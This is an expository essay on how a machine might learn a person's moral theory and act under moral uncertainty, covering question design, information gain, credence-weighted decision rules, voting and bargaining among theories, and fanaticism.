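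Theories that permit any "good enough" option violate the last condition. Brown imagines a utilitarian who permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one available. Given options worth 100, 80 and 120, she permits only 100 and 120, because 80% of 120 is 96. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, she permits both 100 and 80. No single ranking can produce both verdicts, because it would have to place 100 above 80 in the first case and level with it in the second.

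*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) gives a more everyday example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest may take the medium slice of cake when there is a larger one on the plate, but not when the only other slice is smaller. One could restore a ranking by describing the same slice as "the second largest" in the first case and "the largest" in the second. But if the description of each option includes everything else on offer, no option ever appears in two situations, so some ranking will fit any set of verdicts. A learner also can't use such a ranking to predict what the guest would choose from a new set of slices.

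*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues, against Brown, that a consequentialist theory that gives everyone the same aims can include constraints on what each person does. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that deontologists and consequentialists need not disagree about any verdict. Brown's conditions are useful to a learner even if it doesn't settle who counts as a consequentialist, because each condition suggests a new kind of question. The learner can ask the person what somebody else should do in her place, or whether any option is acceptable when all of them break a rule. It can also keep two options fixed and change a third.

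New kinds of question can also distinguish the aggregation theory from the threshold theory with k at 2 in the running example. The two agree at every n because every question counts only deaths. Suppose the machine asks whether it is permissible to cause one death to prevent one death and a serious injury. If the aggregation theory also counts injuries, it permits the act because the outcome is better. The threshold theory with k at 2 forbids the act because it prevents fewer than two deaths. A machine that had asked only about deaths could make a mistake the first time it had to deal with an injury.

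If two theories agree in every possible situation, a machine that follows the wrong one will never do anything the person's own theory forbids. Dietrich and List still count them as different theories, because they give different reasons for the same verdicts. They compare the case to two scientific theories that predict the same observations. Some philosophers of science think only one of the two can be true, while others think the choice matters little. For a value learner, the choice matters little until the person changes her mind. Someone who refuses to kill because God forbids it may agree in every case with someone who refuses because killing violates rights, but only the first would have a reason to reconsider if she lost her faith.

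### Mistakes that look like principles

Two people who hold different theories can also give the same answers because one of them is mistaken about the facts, as some of the meritocrats were about luck. In the running example, the machine tells the person that causing one death will prevent n others, but she may not believe it. Suppose she holds the aggregation theory and thinks the rescue has a 22% chance of working. She then expects one death to save 0.22 × n lives, so she says "no" up to n = 4 and "yes" from 5 onwards. Someone who holds the threshold theory with k at 5 gives the same answers. Asking her about more values of n would only make the learner more confident in a prohibition that she does not accept. Asking her how likely she thinks the rescue is to work would expose the difference.

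Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result about inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, a machine watches what someone does and infers her reward function, a numerical statement of what she wants. To do this, the machine needs some idea of how her wants lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this link, including all her biases and errors, the planner. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

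For example, someone who says "yes" whenever n exceeds 1 may want to save lives and choose well. She may want as many people as possible to die and always pick the option that serves this aim worst. Or she may want nothing and answer by fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same answers, so watching her for longer cannot show which is true. The proof assumes that the machine already knows what she would do in every situation.

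Scientists often break ties like this by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. The perverse explanation is about as short as the sensible one, because reversing both what she wants and how well she pursues it takes very little extra code. The explanation from habit is even shorter, since it needs only a record of what she does. These results depend somewhat on the programming language, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they hold for any reasonable one.

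A machine therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. The learner in the running example has one built in, a flat 10% error rate. This rules out a person who reliably chooses the opposite of what she wants, as well as one whose mistakes all go in the same direction. The person's answers can favour one theory over another only because the designer has already made an assumption about how she makes mistakes.

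Learners can still detect biases that their designers think to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. The study of fairness with limited information also inferred preferences together with errors about luck.

*Identifying moral antecedents of decision-making in discrete choice models* (Szép, 2022) examined a model of how people deliberate before choosing. In two special cases, an analyst could not determine the model's deliberation parameters from choices at all, and simulations of the general model gave biased estimates. Szép also simulated people who choose in a way that hides their motives from an observer. The analyst could still recover their preferences without bias, but with less confidence. A study of the European Parliament looked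 beyond the votes themselves and found that members' moral language helped to explain how they voted, although politicians may also choose such language strategically.

### How much a question can reveal

When theories do disagree, a learner can calculate in advance how useful a question is likely to be. The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the learner has credence p in one of two theories, its entropy is

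H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy measures the learner's uncertainty about which theory is right. With two theories, it is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the learner is certain. The expected information gain of a question is the learner's current entropy minus the entropy it expects to have after hearing the answer.

For the question at n = 3, a learner starting from even odds expects a "yes" with probability 0.58. A "yes" would raise its credence in the aggregation theory to 0.78 and leave 0.77 bits of uncertainty. A "no" would lower that credence to 0.12 and leave 0.53 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.58 × 0.77 + 0.42 × 0.53, or about 0.67 bits, down from 1 bit at even odds, so the expected gain is 0.33 bits.

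The learner can make the same calculation for k, assuming that the threshold theory is right and that each value of k is equally likely.

| Question | Information about which theory she holds | Information about k, if she holds the threshold theory |
|---|---|---|
| n = 3 | 0.33 bits | 0.36 bits |
| n = 7 | 0.20 bits | 0.51 bits |
| n = 20 | 0.10 bits | 0.51 bits |
| n = 100 | 0.03 bits | 0.36 bits |

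The best question for choosing between the theories differs from the best question for estimating k. At n = 3, four of the five thresholds predict a "no" and the aggregation theory predicts a "yes", so the theories disagree about as sharply as they can. But that question is less useful for estimating k, because it separates only one value from the other four. The questions at 7 and 20 split the values two against three, which is as even as five values allow, but more of the thresholds then predict the same answer as the aggregation theory. In *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023) also treat telling models apart and estimating a model's parameters as separate goals, and tell researchers to choose between these goals before designing an experiment.

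A learner that values both kinds of information can add them. It should first halve the figures for k, because there is only a 50% chance that the person holds the threshold theory and has a k to estimate. The total is 0.51 bits at n = 3, 0.46 at 7, 0.36 at 20 and 0.21 at 100, so the question at n = 3 is also the best first question overall.

The best second question depends on the first answer. If she says "no" at n = 3, the learner would find out most about the theory by repeating the question, which would reveal 0.22 bits, compared with 0.11 for asking at n = 7. The repeat would check whether the "no" was a slip. But it would reveal only 0.07 bits about k, while asking at n = 20 would reveal 0.53.

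The machine can expect to gain at most 0.61 of the 1 bit it lacks about the theory, however many questions of this form it asks. These questions cannot provide the rest because of the tie at k = 2, but a question such as the one about the injury could provide some of it.

The ranking of questions also depends on the choice rule. Suppose that people who hold the aggregation theory follow the softmax with λ at 0.3, while those who hold the threshold theory still make errors at a flat 10% rate. The question at n = 3 then yields 0.11 bits about the theory, compared with 0.16 at n = 7, 0.24 at n = 20 and 0.14 at n = 100. Someone who counts lives now often says "no" when three lives are at stake but almost never when twenty are, so a "no" at n = 20 is strong evidence of a prohibition. A designer who is unsure how people make mistakes should therefore prefer questions that do reasonably well under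 several choice rules. In this example, n = 7 yields 0.16 to 0.20 bits under both rules.

Many realistic models are too complicated for calculations like these. Valentin and colleagues explain how to use machine learning to estimate the expected gain for any model that can generate artificial data. They tried the method on tasks in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. Its designs were more efficient than commonly used designs, both for identifying which model described a participant and for estimating that model's parameters.

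They also recommend testing a design on simulated participants before recruiting real ones. They cite a case in which psychologists ran many experiments before anyone noticed that the rival models were indistinguishable under certain conditions. In the running example, simulating people with k = 2 would have revealed the tie just as easily.

### Testing the method against experts

In *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018) compared designs chosen by this kind of calculation with designs chosen by experts. They studied strategy in a simple game rather than ethics, but they also had to distinguish between a few rival accounts of what people do.

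In the game, a random draw selects one of two states, and only the first player learns which. She can stop, which pays both players 1 unit (about $3), or go on, which makes the second player guess the state. A correct guess pays the second player and a wrong one pays the first. The experimenter sets the largest prize, from 2 to 6 units, and the probability of each state.

The researchers started with three models of how people play. In one, players work out the game's equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best response to the other's. Another is similar, except that the second player infers nothing from the first player's decision to continue. In the third, players predict what their opponents will do from how people have played so far. Each model had three free parameters, including the rate of random errors.

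A full calculation would have covered 400 possible designs, more than 56,000 combinations of parameters and about 35 trillion possible sets of results. The researchers instead simulated a sample of likely results and used a search algorithm that concentrates on promising designs. Even a simplified two-player version had taken 72 hours on a computing cluster, while the new method took about an hour on a laptop.

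They then emailed 811 researchers, mainly in economics and behavioural science, and asked which prize and probability would best separate the models. Few of the 55 who finished the survey agreed with one another or felt confident. The most common answer was even odds and the largest prize allowed, 6 units. The calculation also recommended even odds, but with the smallest prize, close to 2. The experts may have expected a bigger prize to make participants concentrate, which the calculation could not account for because its error rate did not depend on the prize.

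In January 2018 the researchers ran five designs online with 14 participants each. The models' fit to the data differed most under the recommended design and under one from a 1996 study with a prize of 3.33. The equilibrium model did best overall, but under the experts' design the model in which players learn from past play did better. Because of this inconsistency, the researchers added a fourth model, in which people repeat whatever has paid off before. It fitted best under all five designs.

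Each design had so few participants that the comparison between the experts and the algorithm is suggestive at most. The fourth model matters more for value learning. The calculation rated designs by how well they would separate the models on the list, not by whether they could show that the list was incomplete. Part of the evidence that it was incomplete came from a design rated as less informative. A value learner that asks only the questions that best separate its theories could also miss signs that none of them fits, so it should ask some questions for variety.

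### Tools that ask people for their theory

A machine might avoid much of this effort by using a questionnaire to identify a person's theory. Seakgwa (2024), in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, built three such questionnaires for Genet, a design by Rautenbach and Keet that lets users choose which moral theory a machine will follow. Most users do not know the philosophical terms, and some may not be aware of having a theory, so the questionnaires had to identify it from their answers.

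Each questionnaire assigned the user to one of four theories: utilitarianism, deontology, egoism (people should do what is best for themselves) or divine command theory (people should do what God commands). One used 34 statements and questions from psychological scales. Another presented 31 short scenarios about values such as care, loyalty and fairness, and converted the scores into a theory with a formula from earlier research. In the third, the user picked one of four principles for each thought experiment, and the principle picked most often determined the user's theory.

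Forty people tried the questionnaires, and 20 completed everything, most of them computer science students. They found all three acceptably easy to use. Seakgwa then checked the results by asking the same people to judge new scenarios and rate plain statements of the four theories.

The classifications predicted these answers poorly. Of the eight people who had picked principles, only two scored highest on their assigned theory when they judged the new scenarios. Three of the eight had chosen the utilitarian principle every time, but two of them scored highest on divine command theory. One of those two had given the plain statement of divine command theory the lowest possible rating, which suggests that the new scenarios were themselves a poor measure. Seakgwa found that the divine command and egoism scenarios did not give consistent results.

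Seakgwa thinks the most likely explanation is that most people who are not philosophers do not have a single preferred moral theory. The developers of one of the psychological scales reached a similar view with a much larger sample. Seakgwa's own results cannot establish this, because each questionnaire had between three and nine users, too few to detect anything but an extremely strong correlation. The tools classified the two participants who specialised in moral philosophy as utilitarians, and both described their own views as kinds of utilitarianism. This match is encouraging, but it covers only two people.

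Even with better questions, forcing every user into one category would have lost information. A user who picks the utilitarian principle three times and the deontological one twice gets the same label as a user who picks the utilitarian principle every time. A learner that reports its credence in each theory would distinguish these two users.

### Asking why

Asking people for their reasons can separate theories that give the same verdicts. Dietrich and List describe a moral theory by which properties of the options matter in a given situation and how those properties weigh against one another. A machine can ask about both. After someone says "yes" at n = 3, it can ask whether it matters to her that she would be causing the death, or what would have to change for her to say "no".

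Suppose the machine has heard so many yeses that the odds have reached their ceiling of 5 to 1 for the aggregation theory. It then asks her to choose between "only the number of deaths matters" and "causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one". Assume people pick the statement that matches their theory 80% of the time. If she picks the first, the odds rise to 20 to 1, which more yeses could never have achieved. If she picks the second, they fall to 1.25 to 1, and the machine has good reason to ask about injuries or other cases that would reveal a weak prohibition.

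The 80% figure is invented, and the real one may be lower. People may hide a motive they expect others to judge, as Szép's simulated people did, or give a reason that sounds respectable but had no influence on their verdict. A machine can check a stated reason by changing the feature she mentions and seeing whether her verdict changes. If she says that causing the death is what matters, she should respond differently when the same number of people would die because she failed to act.

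### Extreme cases, forced choices and question order

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) varied features this way by writing eight versions of each scenario. The versions differed in whether the harm was a means to the good result or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the character acted or failed to act. In one scenario, an architect renovates a park, which deprives residents of it for a while. In other versions of this scenario, she fails to stop a colleague from renovating it, or the city would have closed the park regardless.

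One hundred people judged the scenarios. They found harm less permissible when it was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. They judged acting no worse than failing to act, and rated it slightly more permissible.

The researchers used only mild harms in this experiment because earlier work had found that severe harm can mask the effects of other factors. But the threshold theory depends on a difference between causing harm and allowing it, and these mild cases showed no sign of one. A person may care a great deal about who causes a death even if she doesn't care who closes a park. A learner that asked her only about parks might wrongly conclude that she has no prohibition on killing, while one that asked only about mass death might learn little except that she finds all such outcomes terrible.

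Of the four questions in the running example, only the one with the largest number, n = 100, can separate an absolutist from someone whose threshold is 50. The designer should therefore include cases of varying severity.

A question with only two options can also mislead. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, collected 307 two-option dilemmas and added two more options to each, a compromise between the original two and one that changed the terms of the conflict. Five people judged each dilemma, and they chose one of the added options just over 60% of the time. The values behind their choices also shifted. In the dilemmas based on film plots, an AI model labelled more of the choices as expressing wisdom and fewer as expressing truthfulness or justice.

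The researchers required the added options to be realistic and to reduce the conflict, so people had reason to like them. Choosing one reveals little about which side a person would take if she had to. A machine can learn this from the two-option question, but if it relied on that question alone, it might impose one side on somebody who would have looked for an alternative. It can offer all four options first and, if she picks an added one, ask what she would do if only the original two were possible. People rarely chose the added options in dilemmas about safety and security, so the two-option question may be less misleading there.

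The order of questions can affect the answers too. Suppose someone repeats her first answer to appear consistent. If the learner starts at n = 100 and works down through 20 to 3, she says "yes" each time, and the odds favour the aggregation theory by about 4 to 1. If it starts at 3 and works up, she may say "no" each time, and the odds favour the threshold theory by about 166 to 1. Her view is the same in both cases, but the learner treats each repetition as new evidence.

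Seakgwa presented questions in random order, and Choi and colleagues shuffled the options for the AI models they tested. Randomising prevents one order from biasing the results for a whole group, but it protects less against bias in a single person's answers, because that person sees the questions in only one order. A learner that picks each question based on the last answer cannot fully randomise the order. It can instead put unrelated questions between the ones about killing, and later repeat an early question with a different story around it. If the answer changes, the learner should place less trust in the earlier run of consistent answers.

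## Acting while several theories remain possible

A learner often has to act before it knows which theory is right. Suppose a machine can cause one death to prevent 31. Under the aggregation theory, acting scores 30, the net number of lives saved. A rival, the penalty theory, counts causing a death as 35 extra deaths, so acting scores −5. Refraining scores 0 under both. For now, suppose the machine has credence 0.8 that the penalty theory is correct and 0.2 that the aggregation theory is. Philosophers have proposed several rules for acting on divided credences, and the rules differ on whether this machine should act.

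### Following the most probable theory

The simplest rule is to do what the theory with the highest credence recommends. Gustafsson and Torpman defended a version of this rule, called My Favourite Theory, in 2014. A machine that uses this rule follows the penalty theory and refrains. The best argument for the rule is that the machine never has to compare 5 points on one theory with 30 points on another, a comparison that many philosophers think is meaningless.

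The simple rule of following the most probable theory needs repairs. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he can follow either view at any time, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman prevent this by forbidding him to switch to the view he violated most recently. They also let the next most probable theory decide when the most probable one permits every option.

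Deciding what counts as one theory is harder. Suppose the machine in the running example has credence 0.3 in the aggregation theory and 0.7 in the threshold theory, and splits the 0.7 evenly over the five values of k. Acting would save three people. The threshold theory is the favourite and four of its five settings forbid the act, so the machine refrains. If the designer instead lists each value of k as a separate theory, each has credence 0.14. The aggregation theory is then the favourite and the machine acts, although its credence that the act is wrong is still 0.56.

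Under Gustafsson and Torpman's strict test for counting theories, the designer no longer makes this decision, but the problem gets worse. MacAskill and his co-authors describe Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ only in how much priority they give the worse off. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so under the rule she must follow it even though she is 98% sure it is wrong.

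A related rule, My Favourite Option, avoids this by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, whichever theories permit it. But neither rule accounts for how much is at stake, which can lead to bad results over a series of choices. Suppose a machine divides its credence evenly among three theories and faces three choices. In each choice, acting scores +1 on two theories and −10 on the third, and a different theory gives the −10 each time. Acting is right with probability 2/3 every time, so the machine acts in all three. The total is −8 on every theory, so doing nothing would have been better on all of them.

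My Favourite Theory can also give bad advice about a series of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 because it can recommend a series that is worse in expectation, on every theory the person takes seriously, than another available series.

### Weighing credence by stakes

MacAskill and his co-authors instead recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory recommends an option. The expected choiceworthiness of an option a is

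E(a) = Σ P(T) × V<sub>T</sub>(a)

where P(T) is the credence in theory T and V<sub>T</sub>(a) is the score that T gives the option. Acting comes to 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 30 = +2. Refraining comes to 0, so the machine acts.

The main argument for this rule is that sensible people already treat uncertainty about facts this way. In a well-known example, a doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. One will relieve it without curing it. Of the other two, one is a perfect cure and one is fatal, but she can't tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the partial cure a value of 90, the perfect cure 100 and death −100. Each of the two uncertain drugs is then worth 0 on average, so Jill should prescribe the partial cure, even though she knows that one of the others would be better.

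MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from factual uncertainty. Their example is Sophie, who is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether her doubt concerns what chickens can experience or what makes something a person. If different rules applied to factual and moral doubts, she might have to work out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

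The rule also allows hedging. Susan, another of their characters, gives equal credence to the views that chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and that it has a great deal. One option is permissible on the first view and extremely wrong on the second, and the opposite is true of another. A third is slightly wrong on both. Someone following either of the favourite rules would never choose the third, but it seems the reasonable choice for someone who wants to avoid a serious wrong.

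### Putting theories on one scale

The machine's +2 assumes that a point is worth the same on both theories. If one point on the penalty theory were worth more than 1.5 points on the aggregation theory, the machine should refrain. Here there is good reason to treat the points as equal, because both theories count lives and disagree only about the penalty for causing a death. Philosophers call this the common ground approach. It works when theories share a value, but most pairs of theories share much less than these two. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant have no agreed unit. Kant ranks murder as worse than lying, but his theory probably doesn't imply how much worse.

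Intuitions can sometimes show roughly how to compare the stakes under different theories. Critics worry that even a slight credence in Peter Singer's view, on which people in rich countries must give away much of their income, would oblige everyone to give. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that a person may also have some credence that spending the money on herself is better, so the answer depends on how large each credence is. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. They think common sense requires someone to pay that much to remove a one-in-ten risk that a child will drown, but they are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred risk. They conclude that 10% credence in Singer's view is enough to require giving and that less than 1% may not be. This leaves a very wide range of credences unsettled, even though the comparison is easier than most.

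Another proposal is that every theory places options on one universal scale of moral importance. Two theories could then rank all options identically but score them differently, and it is unclear what could count as evidence for one over the other.

A designer who has no common unit can rescale each theory's scores to have the same spread. The penalty theory's scores of −5 and 0 have a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and +1. The aggregation theory's 30 and 0 become +1 and −1 in the same way. After rescaling, acting scores 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 and refraining scores +0.6, so the machine refrains. The result would be the same if the original 30 were 3 or 3,000.

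This always happens when a designer rescales a single choice between two options, because rescaling preserves only the direction of each theory's preference. Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling each choice separately so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same for every theory. Under his proposal, the machine that faced three choices would again act all three times and score −8 on every theory.

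Rescaling over many choices keeps some information about stakes. Suppose a rights-based theory with credence 0.8 scores every killing at −5, whatever it achieves. The machine expects 100 choices, and the aggregation theory scores acting at 2 in 99 of them and at 30 in the other. If we average the variance within each choice over all 100, the standard deviations are 2.5 for the rights-based theory and 1.8 for the aggregation theory. In the choice where the aggregation theory scores acting at 30, acting scores higher than refraining by 0.8 × (−5 ÷ 2.5) + 0.2 × (30 ÷ 1.8), or about 1.7, so the machine acts. In the other 99, the same calculation gives about −1.4, so it refrains.

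It is hard to decide which choices to average over. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, who proposed equalising the variance, wanted to include every possible option, but there are infinitely many, and nobody has found an obviously correct way to weight them. Rescaling is also a poor substitute for a real common unit. If the penalty theory and the aggregation theory both count lives, the unscaled +2 is the better guide.

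### Voting when theories only rank

Some theories rank options without scoring them. For these, MacAskill and his co-authors recommend the Borda rule, a voting method. An option gets one point from a theory for each option the theory ranks below it, and the machine weights the points by its credence in the theory.

In one example, a judge named Julia is confident that a murder suspect is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. A retrial would delay the acquittal and make a riot much less likely.

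| Option | Utilitarian theory (35%) | Common-sense theory (34%) | Deontological theory (31%) | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Call a retrial | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Acquit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.96 |

Both of the favourite rules would have her convict. The Borda rule chooses the retrial, which is first or second on every theory.

Many voting theorists prefer methods that always elect an option that would beat each of the others head to head. With these methods, a learner that raises its credence in a theory can end up choosing an option that the theory ranks lower. In one of the book's examples, a military commander raises her credence in a strict non-consequentialist theory from 1/16 to 1/4, and a leading method of this kind switches from the theory's second-ranked option to its third. A machine that updates after every answer would run into this problem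 repeatedly. The Borda rule doesn't have it.

The main objection to the Borda rule is that options nobody would choose can change the result. With two options, refraining gets 0.8 points and acting gets 0.2, so the machine that could save 31 people refrains. Suppose it also considers four ways of bungling the act, which would still kill someone but save only 30, 29, 28 or 27 people. The aggregation theory ranks all four below acting properly but above refraining, while the penalty theory ranks them last. Acting properly now gets 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2 points and refraining gets 0.8 × 5 = 4.0, so the machine acts and kills someone.

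### Bargaining between theories

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a moral parliament, an imaginary assembly where each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain over many issues and then vote. To prevent the largest group from winning everything, they bargain as if a lottery would decide each issue, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote.

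Suppose the parliament must settle two choices. In the original choice, acting scores −5 on the penalty theory and +30 on the aggregation theory. In the second, it scores −40 and +2. Without a deal, the delegates expect a 20% chance of acting in each case, which is worth −9 to the penalty delegates and +6.4 to the aggregation delegates. If they agree to act in the first case and refrain in the second, the penalty delegates get −5 and the aggregation delegates get +30, so both groups gain. The best argument for bargaining is that it can take account of stakes in this way without a common scale for the two theories' scores.

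The outcome depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. If the penalty delegates could outvote the others, they would refrain in both cases and have no reason to make a deal. The outcome also depends on which issues the delegates can trade, and a machine facing one urgent choice has none.

Acting on a theory chosen by an actual lottery would be worse than only imagining the lottery. Ecoffet and Lehman consider an agent that picks a theory at random at every step, with probability equal to its credence in that theory. If the agent gives 0.1% credence to a theory that favours shutting down the internet forever, it will eventually do so.

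A person can also be unsure which of these rules to follow, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. Weatherson thinks this regress is fatal to the whole project. Philip Trammell showed that under fairly strong assumptions, the rules' recommendations converge after enough steps.

### Agents trained on trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman built early working versions of two of these ideas with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to get high scores. Their agents moved around small grids where a trolley was about to hit between 1 and 10 people.

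The first method, Nash voting, resembles a parliament whose members vote but don't debate. A separate neural network represents each theory. Each network has a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and it learns to cast them to raise its own theory's score. The agent multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total.

Every network gets the same budget, because scaling budgets by credence can make the result depend on how the designer divides up theories. Suppose casting n votes uses n² units of budget, and each theory's budget equals its credence. With 60% credence, utilitarianism gets √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes, while deontology gets √0.4 ≈ 0.63. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with 20% each, they get 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes together and outvote utilitarianism.

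In the basic trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because each network spent its whole budget of votes whether the stakes were high or low. When the agents faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing how many people the second would involve, the networks learned to save some votes if the stakes in the first were low, so the method took some account of stakes.

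Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In a harder version of the problem, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing. The table gives the scores when ten people are on the main track. The last column gives the average, with equal credences, after rescaling each theory's scores for this one choice.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Average after rescaling |
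|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | +0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option under both theories, but Nash voting almost never chose it. The slightly more probable theory always got its first choice. Agents occasionally compromised if they had trained without knowing which theory they were competing against, which suggests that tactical voting was partly responsible for the lack of compromise.

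The second method, variance voting, makes votes reflect each theory's actual scores. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σ C<sub>i</sub> × (Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − μ<sub>i</sub>(s)) ÷ σ<sub>i</sub>

Here C<sub>i</sub> is the credence in theory i, Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the expected total future score under that theory if the agent takes action a in situation s, and μ<sub>i</sub>(s) is the average of those scores over the available actions. The spread σ<sub>i</sub> is calculated across all the situations the agent meets, as in the example with 100 choices. These agents diverted the trolley when the credences were fairly close, and they gave more weight to utilitarianism as the number of people rose.

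However, irrelevant options can change the outcome of variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman added a button that would harm a great many people, scoring −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. No agent pressed it, but many that had saved the people on the track now did nothing. The button widened the range of utilitarian scores far more than that of deontological scores, so rescaling shrank the utilitarian difference between harming one person and harming several. If we treat the problem as a single choice with five people on the track, utilitarianism needs just over 50% credence to prevail without the button and about 89% with it. Nash voting did not have this problem. In a grid this small, a designer can delete an option that every theory rejects, but it isn't clear how to do so in general.

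Ecoffet and Lehman trained their networks under many different credences, so a designer can later change the credences without retraining the agent. This may be the most useful part of their work for value learning, because a learner whose credences change with each answer would need something similar. Their experiments are otherwise far from real use, since the researchers wrote each theory's scores by hand for a few tiny worlds.

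Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, criticise the trend of treating moral good and bad as just another reward for an agent to maximise. They point out that a verdict differs from the reasons behind it, a difference that a single reward number cannot record. For example, someone who misses a promised dinner with a friend to save a drowning child does the right thing, but she still owes her friend an apology because the promise counted for something.

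A system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keeps several values separate and ranks them in strict order. The agent does as well as it can on the first value before it considers the second. This needs no exchange rate between values, but it permanently fixes their relative importance. Knoks and Slavkovik object that a promise may matter more than someone's welfare in one situation and less in another. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents keep a separate score for each theory until the vote, so an observer can see which theories supported a decision, although each theory's score for an outcome is still a single number.

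Knoks and Slavkovik also criticise a system by Abel and colleagues in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is right, and killing earns 3 if killing is right. The agent can also ask a companion first. Suppose that asking does not reduce the reward, a wrong choice earns nothing, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The average reward is then 0.5 for baking straight away, 1.5 for killing straight away, and 2 for asking first. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the agent behaves morally only by accident, because it is maximising expected reward. This seems too harsh, since an agent that doesn't know what is right can only go by what it expects. A worse problem is that the agent kills three people if nobody is there to ask, because the theory in favour of killing has higher scores.

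### A small credence with enormous stakes

Philosophers call this kind of domination fanaticism. In the original example, the expected score of acting is 30 − cD, where D is the penalty for causing a death and c is the credence in the penalty theory. If D is 35, the machine refrains only when c is above 6/7. If D is three million, it refrains when c is above one in 100,000. Absolutism makes D infinite, so any nonzero credence is enough to stop the machine. No number of "yes" answers brings the credence in absolutism down to exactly zero, so a learner with absolutism on its list would never act.

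*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* formally defines the problem. Szabo and his three co-authors imagine their firefighting robot, FROBO, in a burning house. One room contains a collapsed person, and another has a 50% chance of containing four people. FROBO has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory under which the first room scores −2 and the second −1. It has 1% credence in a deontological theory under which they score −1,000 and −10,000, because the theory forbids abandoning someone in plain danger. The expected scores are −11.98 for the first room and −100.99 for the second, so maximizing expected score sends FROBO to the first room even though it has 99% credence in the theory that favors the second.

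Under their definition, a rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options it starts with, someone can add further theories with a total credence of at most k that take over the ranking. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical for every k, however small. They offer two alternatives that resist extreme scores:

- A trimmed mean ignores the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a total credence of k at each end, and is fanatical only above k.
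- A median rule picks the option with the highest credence-weighted median score and is never fanatical.

In the original example, trimming the mean by 0.1 keeps both theories, so the machine acts. Trimming by 0.2 removes the aggregation theory's +30, so the machine refrains. The median score for acting is −5, so the median rule also refrains. Under the median rule, however, a theory with more than 50% credence always determines the choice, however high the stakes are under the other theories. Like My Favourite Theory, the rule would follow a 51% theory on which an act is trivial over a 49% theory on which it is an atrocity. The paper favours moderate trimming but does not say how much, and the right amount probably depends on whether a 5% chance of a grave wrong is worth worrying about.

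Fanaticism may not be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between giving a benefit to one of 1,000 people, picked at random, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving everybody a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way, but the second option's benefit is larger, so the second seems better. With a billion people, the same reasoning favours an almost hopeless gamble over a certain good. But fanatical agents can prefer a gamble to every one of its possible results, and will sometimes give something up to avoid information. The usual remedies also have problems. Ignoring small probabilities requires an arbitrary cut-off, and small risks add up. Capping the value of outcomes implies that saving a life counts for less when many others are already safe.

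### Credences that change with the option

So far, each theory has had one credence for the whole decision. Szabo and Modgil let the credence vary by situation and by option. For each option, they give each theory a reliability between 0 and 1, multiply its credence by that reliability and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose FROBO starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. In the hospital fire, FROBO's forecasts about the insulin are poor, so utilitarianism's reliability for saving the insulin is 0.1. The credences become 0.13 and 0.87 for that option only.

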